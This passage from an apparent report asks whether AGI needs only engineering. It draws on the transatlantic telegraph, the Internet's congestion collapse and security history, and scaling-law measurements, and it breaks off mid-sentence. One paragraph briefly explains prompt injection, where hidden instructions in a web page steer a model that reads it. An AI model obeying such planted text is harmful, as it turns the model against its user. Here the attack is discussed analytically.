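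Raising the voltage doesn't have the same effect, because V₀ multiplies the whole curve. Doubling the voltage doubles the current at every moment, including what remains of the previous signal, and doesn't make the peak arrive sooner. A stronger current will trip an insensitive receiver earlier, but a more sensitive receiver does the same without straining the insulation.

### The surgeon's experiments

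Thomson was sure that a current would get across the Atlantic. Old Maths New Science's *The maths behind the trans-Atlantic telegraph cable* (2017) quotes him telling Stokes, "We may be sure beforehand that the American telegraph will succeed". But a cable that took minutes to send each word would never pay for itself. Field's backers got the answer they needed from Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electricity in his thirties.

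In August 1856, after testing lengths of real cable awaiting shipment, Whitehouse announced that the law of squares was "a fiction of the schools". He had measured a delay of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire and 0.79 seconds through 498 miles, so six times the length took about ten times as long, while Thomson's law seemed to require thirty-six. When he doubled the length from 500 to 1,000 miles, the number of pulses he could send in a given time fell from 350 to 270, but the law predicted fewer than 90. He had also joined three separate wires to imitate a thick one and found that the delay increased.

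Thomson's first reply was weak, because he insisted that the results were "perfectly consistent with my theory" but could not yet say how. A few weeks later he explained that the simple law of squares held only for certain ways of sending and detecting a signal, and that Whitehouse's batteries and heavy receivers did not meet the conditions. He added that three separately insulated wires were a poor substitute for one thick wire, because each had its own surface to charge. These points were correct, but Thomson also had to admit that he had misjudged the Black Sea cable, whose real trouble was bad instruments. He now thought it should have carried about 100 words a minute instead of five, and that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry a letter every 3.5 seconds, fast enough to be profitable.

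In late 1856 an investor would have had trouble choosing between the two theories. Thomson's was correct, but his practical estimate had been wrong by a factor of twenty, while Whitehouse had careful measurements to support his incorrect theory. The necessary equation was in print before Field founded his company, which gives the comparison some support, but the people spending the money had no settled science to rely on. Thomson himself joined the company's board that December and was soon praising Whitehouse's apparatus.

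### The cable of 1858

The Atlantic Telegraph Company raised £350,000, although the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought the job would cost about £2 million. The company promised in its prospectus that the telegraph would be working by the following summer. According to Hunt's chapter, a committee of three men, none of them a cable engineer, recommended a core with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile and did not mention the electrical qualities of the copper or the gutta-percha in its report. Charles Bright, the chief engineer, later said he had wanted nearly four times as much copper. Field answered "Pooh, nonsense" when Whitehouse asked for three more months to test samples.

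After the manufacturers had started work, Thomson measured samples of copper wire and found that some conducted nearly twice as well as others that were supposedly just as pure. Until then almost everyone, including Thomson, had assumed that all reasonably pure copper conducted equally well. He persuaded the board to specify conductivity for the 900 miles of cable it ordered after the failed expedition of 1857. Hunt identifies this order as the first contract to set a cable's electrical quality. Testing raised the price from £40 to £42 a mile. The other 2,000 miles or so still contained untested wire.

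Hot sun had also melted the gutta-percha in many miles of that cable. It had spent a winter in open sheds, and a North Atlantic gale had thrown it about in the ship's hold. It snapped on both attempts to lay it in 1857 and on three more in June 1858. On 5 August 1858, to general surprise, the ships landed both ends.

Whitehouse took charge at Valentia, on the Irish side. He sent signals with induction coils five feet long, which turned battery current into pulses of probably thousands of volts. To receive signals, he had designed heavy relays that were supposed to mark a paper tape. The relays never worked properly, and the longest complete word Valentia received on one was "be". After a few days the operators switched to Thomson's mirror galvanometer, and the first readable words they received on it from Newfoundland were "Repeat, please." In this instrument, a tiny mirror turns with the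 current and moves a spot of light along a scale.

Queen Victoria's greeting to the American president was fewer than 100 words long but took more than sixteen hours to send. Part of that time was lost because Whitehouse, against the board's orders, had sent men to lift the cable in the harbour and look for a fault. *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse* (Hunt, 1996) reports that Newfoundland repeated the message back in only 67 minutes, and that Valentia read it on the mirror galvanometer. The same cable was therefore many times faster with a better receiver. On 17 August the board dismissed Whitehouse and put Thomson in charge. By early September the insulation had failed and the cable had stopped working.

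### How much of it was Whitehouse's fault

Popular accounts say that Whitehouse destroyed the cable with his coils. PBS, for example, says he overloaded it until the insulation burned out. If that were the full explanation, the failure would show only that an amateur had ignored known science.

Hunt gives a more complicated account. Whitehouse used the coils steadily for only a few days at Valentia, although his assistant in Newfoundland used them for longer. The pulses most likely worsened existing faults. Thomson and a colleague traced the fatal fault to a point hundreds of miles out to sea, where nobody could then repair it. Whitehouse hadn't chosen the cable's design, and he had asked for thicker insulation and more testing. But he mailed the directors paper tapes that appeared to come from his relays, when his operators had actually read the signals from Thomson's instrument.

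Hunt concludes that Whitehouse deserved a substantial share of the blame, but that Field and Bright arguably deserved as much. In the 1996 article he also blames the manufacturers and calls Whitehouse a convenient "fall guy". The company could disown him without discrediting the rest of the industry, because nobody else used his methods.

The cable therefore failed mainly because of haste and bad handling. A defender of the comparison can fairly call these faults practical, but they were hard to prevent while the industry had no agreed way to measure them. Whitehouse measured the strength of his electrical pulses by how much weight they could lift with an electromagnet, and no one else could compare his numbers with their own.

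### What changed by 1866

In 1859 an even more expensive cable failed in the Red Sea, and the British government and the company set up a joint inquiry. By the time it reported in April 1861, companies had laid more than 11,000 miles of submarine cable, of which only a little over 3,000 still worked. The committee blamed the failures on causes that "might have been guarded against had adequate preliminary investigation been made", as quoted in PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*. *Redeeming Failure* (2020), a later chapter of the book containing Hunt's account of 1858, describes the report as the bible of British cable practice. The report replaced private methods like Whitehouse's with standard materials and precise measurement.

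Most of the scientific changes were in measurement. In 1861, largely at Thomson's urging, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee that produced essentially the ohms, amps and volts still in use. A buyer could now write a maximum resistance into a contract, and a supplier in another city could test for it. In 1862 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin reported to the Royal Society on signals through various lengths of a single cable, an experiment much closer to Thomson's theory than Whitehouse's had been. Engineers also accepted what the theory implied about copper. The new core conducted three times as well as the old one, according to Naval Gazing's *Submarine Cables Part 3* (2026), and engineers of the day rated it at seventeen words a minute, compared with three or four for the old one.

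The practical changes were at least as important. The company had more money and took its time. Brunel's ship, the *Great Eastern*, could carry the whole cable, so the crew did not have to join two halves in mid-ocean. The cable's armour was more than twice as strong. Even so, the 1865 expedition failed. Brittle iron wires in the armour broke under the weight of the coils above them and pierced the insulation, and the crew at first suspected sabotage. While they were hauling in a damaged section, the cable snapped about two-thirds of the way across.

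Fixing this required no new theory. For the 1866 attempt, the company changed the armour wires, tested the cable continuously during laying, and fitted machinery that could haul it back over the stern. The *Great Eastern* reached Newfoundland on 27 July 1866 after an uneventful fortnight. It then went back, raised the broken 1865 cable from about two miles down, and completed it.

A list of improvements doesn't show exactly how much of the success came from science. The theory explained why extra copper would help, for example, but buying it required a larger budget. The comparison describes the last year of the project well but is much less accurate about 1856, when the company chose its conductor on the advice of people who had misunderstood the central problem.

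### Later cables

Thomson's equation was itself incomplete. It leaves out inductance, the tendency of a current to resist changes in its own strength. In the 1880s the English telegrapher and mathematician Oliver Heaviside put it in:

∂²V/∂x² = LC ∂²V/∂t² + (RC + LG) ∂V/∂t + RGV

Here L is the inductance of each mile and G is the leakage through its insulation. Notes from Purdue University explain that setting both to zero gives Thomson's equation, which is a good approximation for slowly varying signals. Telegraph signals on long cables were slow enough for this approximation. For speech, which varies much faster, Heaviside found that if R/L equals G/C, all frequencies travel at the same speed and fade at the same rate, so a signal arrives weaker but with its shape intact. Few practical engineers expected this result, which meant that adding inductance would improve most lines.

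This was new science, and it grew out of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field. Thomson was the most respected cable expert alive, but according to Hunt, he never took up Maxwell's theory except for a few years after 1888. Although Thomson had been right in 1856, he was not a reliable guide to what was still missing thirty years later.

The first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, opened in 1956 and carried 36 conversations. Speech signals fade out over that distance in an ordinary cable, so the engineers built about fifty amplifiers, called repeaters, into each of its two lines. The repeaters depended on vacuum tubes and the theory of feedback amplifiers, which didn't exist in 1866 but were well established by the 1950s. The hard part was making tubes that would run on the seabed for twenty years without maintenance, so it would have been about right to say in 1950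 that only engineering remained.

TAT-8, the first optical cable across the Atlantic, followed in 1988 with room for about 40,000 calls. It needed semiconductor lasers, which came out of quantum physics, and extremely clear glass. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that impurities caused most of the loss of light in glass fibres and that manufacturers could in principle remove them. They set a target of 20 decibels per kilometre, at which one per cent of the light survives each kilometre. The glassmaker Corning reached it in 1970, and from then on the work looked more and more like engineering.

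In both cases the builders had most of the science they needed when they started, but that science could not have come from improving the previous generation of cable. Improving copper cables, for example, would never have led to glass fibre. In 1866 the science was nearly finished for sending a legible telegram, but it had hardly begun for telephoning New York from London.

### Nine years

A defender of the completion claim can reply that lasting success came in July 1866, only nine years after the first attempt in August 1857. Much of the delay was financial, and the American Civil War took up four of those years. The missing science also arrived without great upheaval. Thomson derived his equation in days because the mathematics already existed, and a committee set standard units in a few years.

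This is a good reply, but it supports the routine reading, on which ordinary research supplies the new ideas, better than the sufficiency reading. The company's 1856 methods did not produce a usable telegraph. The company needed new knowledge about copper, measurement and receivers, which competent people found once they were looking. Nobody had told the shareholders of 1856 that the process would include a failed cable and a public inquiry.

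The project also produced much of the science. Retardation had been no great problem on overhead land lines and became one only when companies laid long cables. Thomson discovered the differences in copper because he was a director of a company that was buying thousands of miles of it. He always maintained that cable telegraphy and electrical science had advanced each other, and Hunt agrees. An AI developer could reasonably take this as an argument for building now and learning along the way, but it is a poor argument for cutting research, because the learning depended on someone like Thomson measuring wire when the schedule didn't require it.

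### Where AI differs

Thomson could measure a short piece of wire and calculate roughly what 2,000 miles of it would do, because his equation followed from the behaviour of electric charge. AI developers have no comparable equation, only scaling laws fitted to past training runs. Both sides in 1856 also agreed that retardation was the obstacle and argued only about its size, whereas Amodei and Sutskever disagree about whether the models' need for so much data is an obstacle at all.

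Other differences favour the AI developers. A cable that stops a mile short of Newfoundland is worthless, but developers can already sell products they build on the way to AGI. They can also test an idea on a small model before training a large one, and replace a faulty model much more easily than Field could raise a cable from the seabed. Because they can recover from many more failures than he could, trial and error should take them further.

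Engineering will help AI developers most with failures they can see. When the 1858 cable failed, it stopped carrying signals, and everyone at both ends knew it. An AI system with a hidden fault can keep giving fluent and mostly correct answers, so its developers may not discover the fault until the system has done harm.

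## The comparison with the early Internet

The Internet is a better precedent for the claim that only engineering remains than the Atlantic telegraph, whose builders chose their first cable before they understood what limited its speed. Internet engineers published the lasting version of their basic rules, called TCP/IP, in September 1981. On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the Internet grew, switched to them. Most data sent around the world still travels in packets that follow these rules or close descendants of them.

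Growth since then has come mainly from capacity and from products such as the web, while others worked on controlling spam, fraud and attacks. In 1986 the network had 10,000 users, and 56 kilobits per second counted as fast, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Today undersea cables carry around 99 per cent of international data, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *How the Internet Crosses Oceans Without You Noticing*. The lasers and glass fibres in those cables required new science, but TCP/IP did not have to change to use them.

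A defender of the completion claim can therefore say that a finished design does not have to contain every later invention, as long as it leaves room for them. If the transformer is such a design, AI safety is something like spam filtering, a permanent job that never requires rethinking the underlying design.

### Packets and gateways

The telephone network reserved a circuit for each call. A packet-switched network cuts a message into small pieces, puts an address on each, and passes them from switch to switch, so that many conversations can share one line. Several such networks existed by the early 1970s, but they used different addresses, packet sizes and timings. In *A Protocol For Packet Network Intercommunication* (1974), Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn proposed joining them with machines called gateways. A gateway reads a packet's destination, reformats the packet for the next network,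 and splits it if it is too big. The receiving computer puts the pieces back together.

In the later design, the Internet Protocol (IP) carries each packet without guaranteeing that it will arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the two computers at the ends, numbers the data, acknowledges what arrives, and resends whatever is lost.

TCP and IP were a single protocol in 1974. David Clark, who took over responsibility for the architecture in 1981, explains why they were split in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). Some uses, such as live speech, worked better without reliable delivery. If one packet of speech is lost, a reliable protocol holds back everything behind it until a replacement arrives, but a listener would barely notice a short silence. The designers therefore made IP a simple building block and let each application choose what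 to put on top.

Clark adds that the 1974 paper did not particularly emphasise the independent, unguaranteed packet, which later became the system's defining feature. He attributes such changes to repeated building and testing before the standards were set. So the principles were known before the large-scale building of the 1980s and 1990s, but not before the first systems were built. The analogy therefore doesn't show whether frontier AI is now at a stage like the Internet's in 1974 or in 1983.

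People at the time also could not easily tell whether the 1981 design of TCP/IP would last, and we know that it did only with hindsight. As late as 1990, the American government began requiring its agencies to buy networks that followed OSI, a rival set of standards that most experts expected to replace TCP/IP.

### The collapse of October 1986

The network nearly failed three years after the switch. Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) reports that in October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that had taken half a second to send would have taken almost seven minutes.

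The cause was a feedback loop in the way computers resent lost data. A sender that receives no acknowledgement within a certain time assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy network, packets wait in queues. If ρ is the share of capacity in use, both the average delay and its variation grow roughly in proportion to

1 / (1 − ρ)

At half capacity this is 2, at 75 per cent it is 4, and at 90 per cent it is 10. The TCP specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet, which Jacobson calculated could cope with loads of at most 30 per cent. Above that, senders began resending packets that were merely late, which Jacobson called the equivalent of "pouring gasoline on a fire". The duplicates lengthened the queues, which delayed more packets and produced more duplicates.

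Faster local networks made this worse. Offices were installing networks that ran at 10 million bits per second, while the ARPANET's long-distance lines ran at 56,000. A computer that sent eight packets at full local speed delivered them to the first gateway at about 200 times the rate the long-distance line could carry. The engineer John Nagle had described this kind of failure in 1984 and named it congestion collapse, but the standard software still had no adequate defence against it.

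### How Jacobson's method works

Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels started from a principle they called the conservation of packets: once a connection is running steadily, the sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgements show when that has happened. Because they return at the pace of the slowest link, a sender that waits for them automatically matches that pace.

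They first repaired the timer. The new software tracked the average round-trip time, A, and also the average size of the deviations from it, D. With each new measurement M it made small corrections:

A ← A + (M − A)/8

D ← D + (|M − A| − D)/4

It then waited A + 2D before resending. Suppose the average delay, A, is 200 milliseconds. The old rule waits 400. If the variation in the delays, D, is 10 milliseconds, the new rule waits 220, so it resends lost packets sooner. If D is 150, it waits 500, so it doesn't resend packets that are just late.

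With a better timer, silence usually meant that a packet really had been lost, and on most lines packets got lost because a queue had overflowed. Senders could therefore treat a loss as a sign of congestion. Each sender kept a number called the congestion window, the most packets it would have in transit at once, and adjusted it as follows:

1. Start with a window of one packet.
2. Add one packet for every acknowledgement, which doubles the window in each round trip.
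3. When a packet is lost, record half the current window as a threshold and go back to one packet.
4. Double again up to the threshold, then add only one packet per round trip until the next loss.

If the loss comes at a window of 16, for instance, the threshold is 8. The window in the following round trips is 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11 and so on, and reaches 16 again in the twelfth. The sender quickly returns to a rate that is probably safe and then increases it gradually.

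Adding slowly and cutting by half also makes sharing fairer. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, proved this for a simplified network in which all users receive the same signal at the same time. Suppose two users share a line that can carry 20 packets, and one has 16 in transit while the other has 2. Both add one per round until the total exceeds 20, and then both halve. The first cut leaves them with 9 and 2, the second with 7 and 3.5, and the third with 6 and 4.25. Adding the same amount to both keeps the gap between them constant, and every cut halves it. Chiu and Jain measured fairness among n users with loads x₁ to xₙ by

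F = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²)

which is 1 when all shares are equal. In the example it rises from 0.62 to 0.97 in three cuts. If users both added and subtracted fixed amounts, the gap would never close.

Jacobson tested the method by sending a megabyte from each of four machines over one shared link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and one of the four connections got less than a tenth of its fair share. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats. Sharing was also more equal, though the two slower connections still got a little over half the rate of the two faster ones.

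### Was this science or engineering?

Slow start and congestion avoidance took three lines of code each and ran only on the sending computers, so nobody had to change the gateways or the packet format. In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels blamed much of the trouble on the software that implemented the protocols rather than on the protocols themselves. Some of the numbers were educated guesses. Jacobson wrote "Without justification" when he introduced the rule of increasing the window by a constant amount, called his argument for halving the window "handwaving", and thought an increase of one packet was almost certainly too large.

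But he got to these rules by asking why the network had failed and using queueing theory and control theory to answer, which is science in this report's sense. The original design also had a real gap. The risky timer setting was in the TCP specification, and Clark's paper, published in the same year as Jacobson's, doesn't mention congestion. In 2013, Clark wrote that congestion had been so bad that the Internet was in danger of failing the most basic requirement, that it works.

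The episode fits the routine reading best. The network needed new ideas, and competent people found them within about two years of the collapse, several at nearly the same time. Jacobson and Karels developed slow start without knowing that Jain had published a scheme much like it some months earlier, and they took their rule for cutting the window from a talk he gave in 1987. Whether the episode fits the sufficiency reading depends on what counts as a known method. Known methods were enough if the term covers packets and TCP/IP in general, but not if it covers only TCP as people ran it in 1986.

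The theory took longer. In 2002, Gorinsky and Vin's *Extended Analysis of Binary Congestion Control* showed that Chiu and Jain had been wrong to say that their preferred rule reaches fair shares faster than any other stable rule of its kind. That same year, *Exploring Congestion Control*, by Akella, Seshan and colleagues, reopened the question of which rule to use, because the conditions behind the original choice had changed. Researchers also kept working on the method itself. One of the biggest advances, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, was the discovery that rising delay can reveal congestion before any packet is lost. TCP Vegas used this then-controversial idea in 1994, and Google's BBR is a later descendant. The Internet worked for decades while researchers were still improving and explaining one of its essential parts.

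### Security after the fact

Engineers successfully repaired the Internet later by adding congestion control. Security is a harder test of later repair, and it bears directly on whether developers can reduce a technology's risks once its design is settled.

Clark's 1988 paper lists seven goals for the Internet in order of importance. The first is that communication must continue when networks or gateways fail, and the last is accountability for the resources people use. The word "security" does not appear in the list. In 2013 Clark found this odd, and noted that the paper contained no hint that someone might cause a failure on purpose.

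The first goal also made security harder. The designers kept all the information about a conversation in the two computers at its ends, so that it could continue if any gateway between them broke down. But a gateway that stores nothing about a conversation can do little to check whether the computers are behaving properly. The designers tolerated this because the first experiments involved only a few machines, which they could control.

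On 2 November 1988, a few months after Clark's and Jacobson's papers came out, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between machines. It spread by exploiting faults in common mail and user-lookup programs, guessing passwords, and using lists of other machines that a computer was set to trust. A rough estimate at the time was that it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected to the Internet. It did so much damage because it often reinfected machines that already had a copy, until running the copies left no capacity for other work.

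TCP/IP worked as designed and delivered the worm's packets like any others. Administrators closed the holes the worm had used within days, and the American government funded a permanent emergency response team. This looks like the sort of risk reduction that the completion claim refers to. But the worm got in through the lookup program because of an error in which a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside. Errors of this type remained a leading source of security holes for decades.

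Encryption turned out better. According to Clark, the designers decided early that the computers at each end of a connection should protect the secrecy and integrity of messages. When web companies needed encryption in the 1990s, they could add it to browsers and websites without changing the network, and most web traffic is now encrypted.

Routing and naming have been much harder to fix. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and under the original rules neighbouring networks accept these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company, trying to block YouTube at home, accidentally announced to the rest of the world that it was the route to YouTube, and the site was unreachable for about two hours. Operators can now sign a record of who may announce which addresses, but the usual check covers only a route's origin,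 not its path. The system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses has a similar weakness, because its original version gave no proof that an answer was genuine. Engineers have been working on digital signatures for it since the 1990s, but most names still lack them.

A company or user could install any of the easier repairs without waiting for others and benefit at once, but a signed route protects little until many other networks check the signature. The same problem has slowed the replacement of the Internet's addresses. In the mid-1970s the designers considered variable-length addresses but rejected them because they were hard to process on the routers of the day. They settled on 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion addresses. Clark wrote in 2013 that the move to longer addresses "is proving really hard."

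AI developers can usually retrain or replace their own models without asking anyone else, which is a large advantage over the people who maintain the Internet's routing. The exception is a model whose weights they have published, because they can't recall the copies. But it isn't always clear whether a weakness is a local bug or part of the basic design. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads. A transformer processes its user's instructions and the page's text as the same kind of tokens, so this weakness may be closer to the missing proof in routing than to a faulty mail program. Anyone who leaves alignment for later is assuming that its problems will be the kind that can be fixed later.

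### Where frontier AI differs

The Internet's designers wrote down what their protocols should do, and programmers could check an implementation against the text. Nobody writes a comparable specification of a frontier model's abilities; developers train the model and then test it to find out what it can do.

Clark's account makes this difference smaller than it first appears. He wrote in 1988 that tools for checking protocols tested their logic but almost never their performance, and that engineers who had shown a system to be logically correct often then found faults that made it ten times slower. Congestion collapse also arose without anyone specifying it, from many computers following sensible-looking rules at once. But afterwards Jacobson could read the code, follow individual packets and work out the cause with existing mathematics, whereas researchers can inspect every weight of a model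 and still be unable to explain one of its mistakes.

Clark noted in 2013 that the Internet's recovery mechanisms were so good that they also hid programming errors, with a slow connection as the only symptom. Users at least notice a slow connection, and Jacobson's method worked because a lost packet was an easily detected and fairly reliable sign of congestion. The hidden faults of an AI model often give no such sign.

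The goals differ even more. The Internet's main goal was to make existing networks work together, and a small version already did so before the great expansion, which extended a service people could already use. For someone whose goal is a useful assistant, AI is in much the same position. The goal of AGI is different because, on most definitions, today's models haven't reached it. Supporters of the sufficiency reading have to show that enlarging the models will produce AGI, and the Internet's history contains no comparable step.

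Clark also admitted that the Internet's designers were so pleased with how well it worked that they tended to overlook what it did badly. They often dismissed applications it could not support well, such as the remote control of vehicles, as unimportant. AI developers could similarly declare their science finished by dismissing whatever their models do poorly as unnecessary.

### What historical comparisons are good for

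A precedent can refute a sweeping claim. For example, the Internet shows that a technology can grow enormously on a decades-old design, and its routing troubles show that engineers cannot always add security later. Precedents also suggest where to look for trouble, such as in the interactions among thousands of systems that work well separately. They are much weaker as forecasts, because people choose them after the outcome is known. People compare AI with the Internet, but not with OSI, the rival set of network protocols that lost to the Internet's.

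The historian Adam Tooze makes a related objection in *Against historic normalization* (October 2026). He argues that people who are uncertain about the present reach for a story from the past with a reassuring, often unspoken, ending. His main target is the comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thinks such analogies make us underestimate the danger and, above all, how new the situation is. One difference he points to is economic. Stopping the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas AI development now depends on enormous private investment.

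His objection applies well to the Internet comparison, because that story ends with a network almost everyone uses. But the objection concerns why people choose analogies, and a comforting analogy may still be accurate. Jacobson's repair worked. Testing the comparison means asking whether AI has the features that made the repair possible, such as a clear warning signal and a fix that each developer can install alone.

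Supporters of the completion claim conclude from the history of the Internet that it is time to build. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude from the same history that adoption is slow and that the building will take longer than the builders expect. They count electricity and the Internet as "normal" technologies, however much these changed the world. They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products and from their adoption, and expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

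They agree with the completion claim on one point, since they think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. But they don't say invention is over. They compare their forecast with one made at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been sensible to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict the computer.

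## Measurements of scaling and of where past gains came from

AI researchers have measured for years how their models improve with size, data and computing power. These measurements are the best evidence that known methods can go a long way, and they support the sufficiency reading without relying on examples from networking.

The idea that methods which exploit computation work best in the long run is older than most of the measurements. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton explained that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the quickest improvement comes from building in human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so within a few years a method that can use the extra computation overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that can do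 this.

### A formula for the error

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, found that a language model's error falls smoothly as a power of the computation used to train it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives their exponent as 0.057, so ten times the computation lowers the error by about 12 per cent.

Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models and comparatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion weights, and concluded that the model and its training text should grow at the same rate. Part of the apparent disagreement arose because Kaplan's team used smaller models and did not count the weights that turn tokens into numbers.

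Hoffmann's team summarised its results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, so it corresponds to the entropy H(p) in the formula behind Cho's first example. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited text. A and B scale these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

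Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs. The usual procedure starts an optimisation program from every point on a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes. In Hoffmann's case the program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered the problem after reconstructing 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Hoffmann's team had reported an uncertainty so small that it would have taken about 600,000 runs to achieve. Its constants also implied training on about 70 tokens per weight, although the team had used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake. With the corrected constants, the formula is

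L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Using ten times as many weights divides the first penalty by 10^0.3478, or about 2.23, and training on ten times as much text divides the second by 10^0.3658, or about 2.32.

| Weights | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for limited text | Error L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
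| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the second and third models each take ten times as much computation as the first, the fourth takes a hundred times as much, and the fifth ten thousand times as much. With an error of 2.53, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^2.53, or about 12.6, equally likely tokens. The first hundredfold increase in computation reduces this number to 8.4 and the second to 7.1, but no increase can bring it below 6.2.

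Enlarging only the model or only the training dataset soon brings little further improvement. An infinitely large model trained on the same 20 billion tokens would still have an error of 2.17, worse than the 2.13 from making both the model and the dataset ten times larger.

The formula supports the sufficiency reading because the error keeps falling as long as developers can supply more of both ingredients. But each step takes a hundred times more computation than the last and reduces the error by less than half as much. The corrected constants are also uncertain. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per weight.

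### What the formula leaves out

L is the average error over all kinds of text, and most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with mathematics or programming. A model could become much better at proofs while L hardly changed, so the formula can't predict any particular ability.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, get closer to abilities by relating computation directly to test scores. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. If y is the share of correct answers, their regression is

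ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

C is the amount of computation used in training. "Period" covers methods that the whole field shares at a given time, and "developer" covers what one company does better than others. Using ten times as much computation adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, was trained with almost 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. Computation accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's predicted performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. By this calculation, scaling alone could explain the entire improvement at the frontier. This is about as strong as statistical support for the sufficiency reading gets.

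The result has two weaknesses as evidence that no new ideas were necessary. The sample begins five years after the transformer was invented, so it can't show what would have happened without that invention. The regression also assumes that a better method helps small and large models by the same factor. If a method helps mainly large models, the regression attributes much of its benefit to computation. Methods made a large difference away from the frontier, where the computation that the major developers needed for a modest score of 15 per cent (adjusted for guessing) fell by a factor of 50.

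The scaling formula also assumes that more text of the same quality is always available. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found the formula too inflexible to describe extremely long training runs, and obtained different constants from its own data. It has also become unclear which weights N should count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per weight if we count all its weights, but about 670 if we count only the weights active for each token.

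Finally, researchers don't agree on why the error follows a power law. One proposal is that predicting text requires a huge number of small skills, some needed much more often than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first. Other proposals start from the geometry of the data. Thomson could work out in advance where his law of squares would stop holding, but developers can't do this for the power law without an agreed explanation.

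### Scaling reinforcement learning

The pretraining formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of developers' computing power. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to look for an equivalent. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

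R is the share of new test problems the model solves, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and C is the computation used for reinforcement learning. R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. If k is 1, the model makes 91 per cent of its possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times C_mid.

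The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and the next 50,000 hours followed its forecast closely. The ceiling varied between recipes. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Before this change, the software that generated the answers and the software that updated the weights had computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Many other popular adjustments only made the model reach its ceiling sooner.

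More chips would not have raised the older recipe's ceiling of 0.52. A numerical correction that another developer, MiniMax, had already found did raise it. Khatri and colleagues present their whole recipe as a combination of existing methods. This fits the view that the work is routine engineering very well, at least for mathematics problems with answers that software can check.

A recipe's ceiling also depends on the model and the set of problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such curves forecast later training more reliably for some mixtures of training problems and some tests than for others.

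### The price of longer reasoning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) doubts that developers can afford to scale up reinforcement learning much further. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, each showing the model's score on a mathematics competition as compute grows about a hundredfold. Extra test-time compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

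The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. Suppose that multiplying test-time compute by f₁ improves the score by s · log f₁. To get the same improvement from reinforcement learning, a developer has to multiply it by a factor f₂ for which

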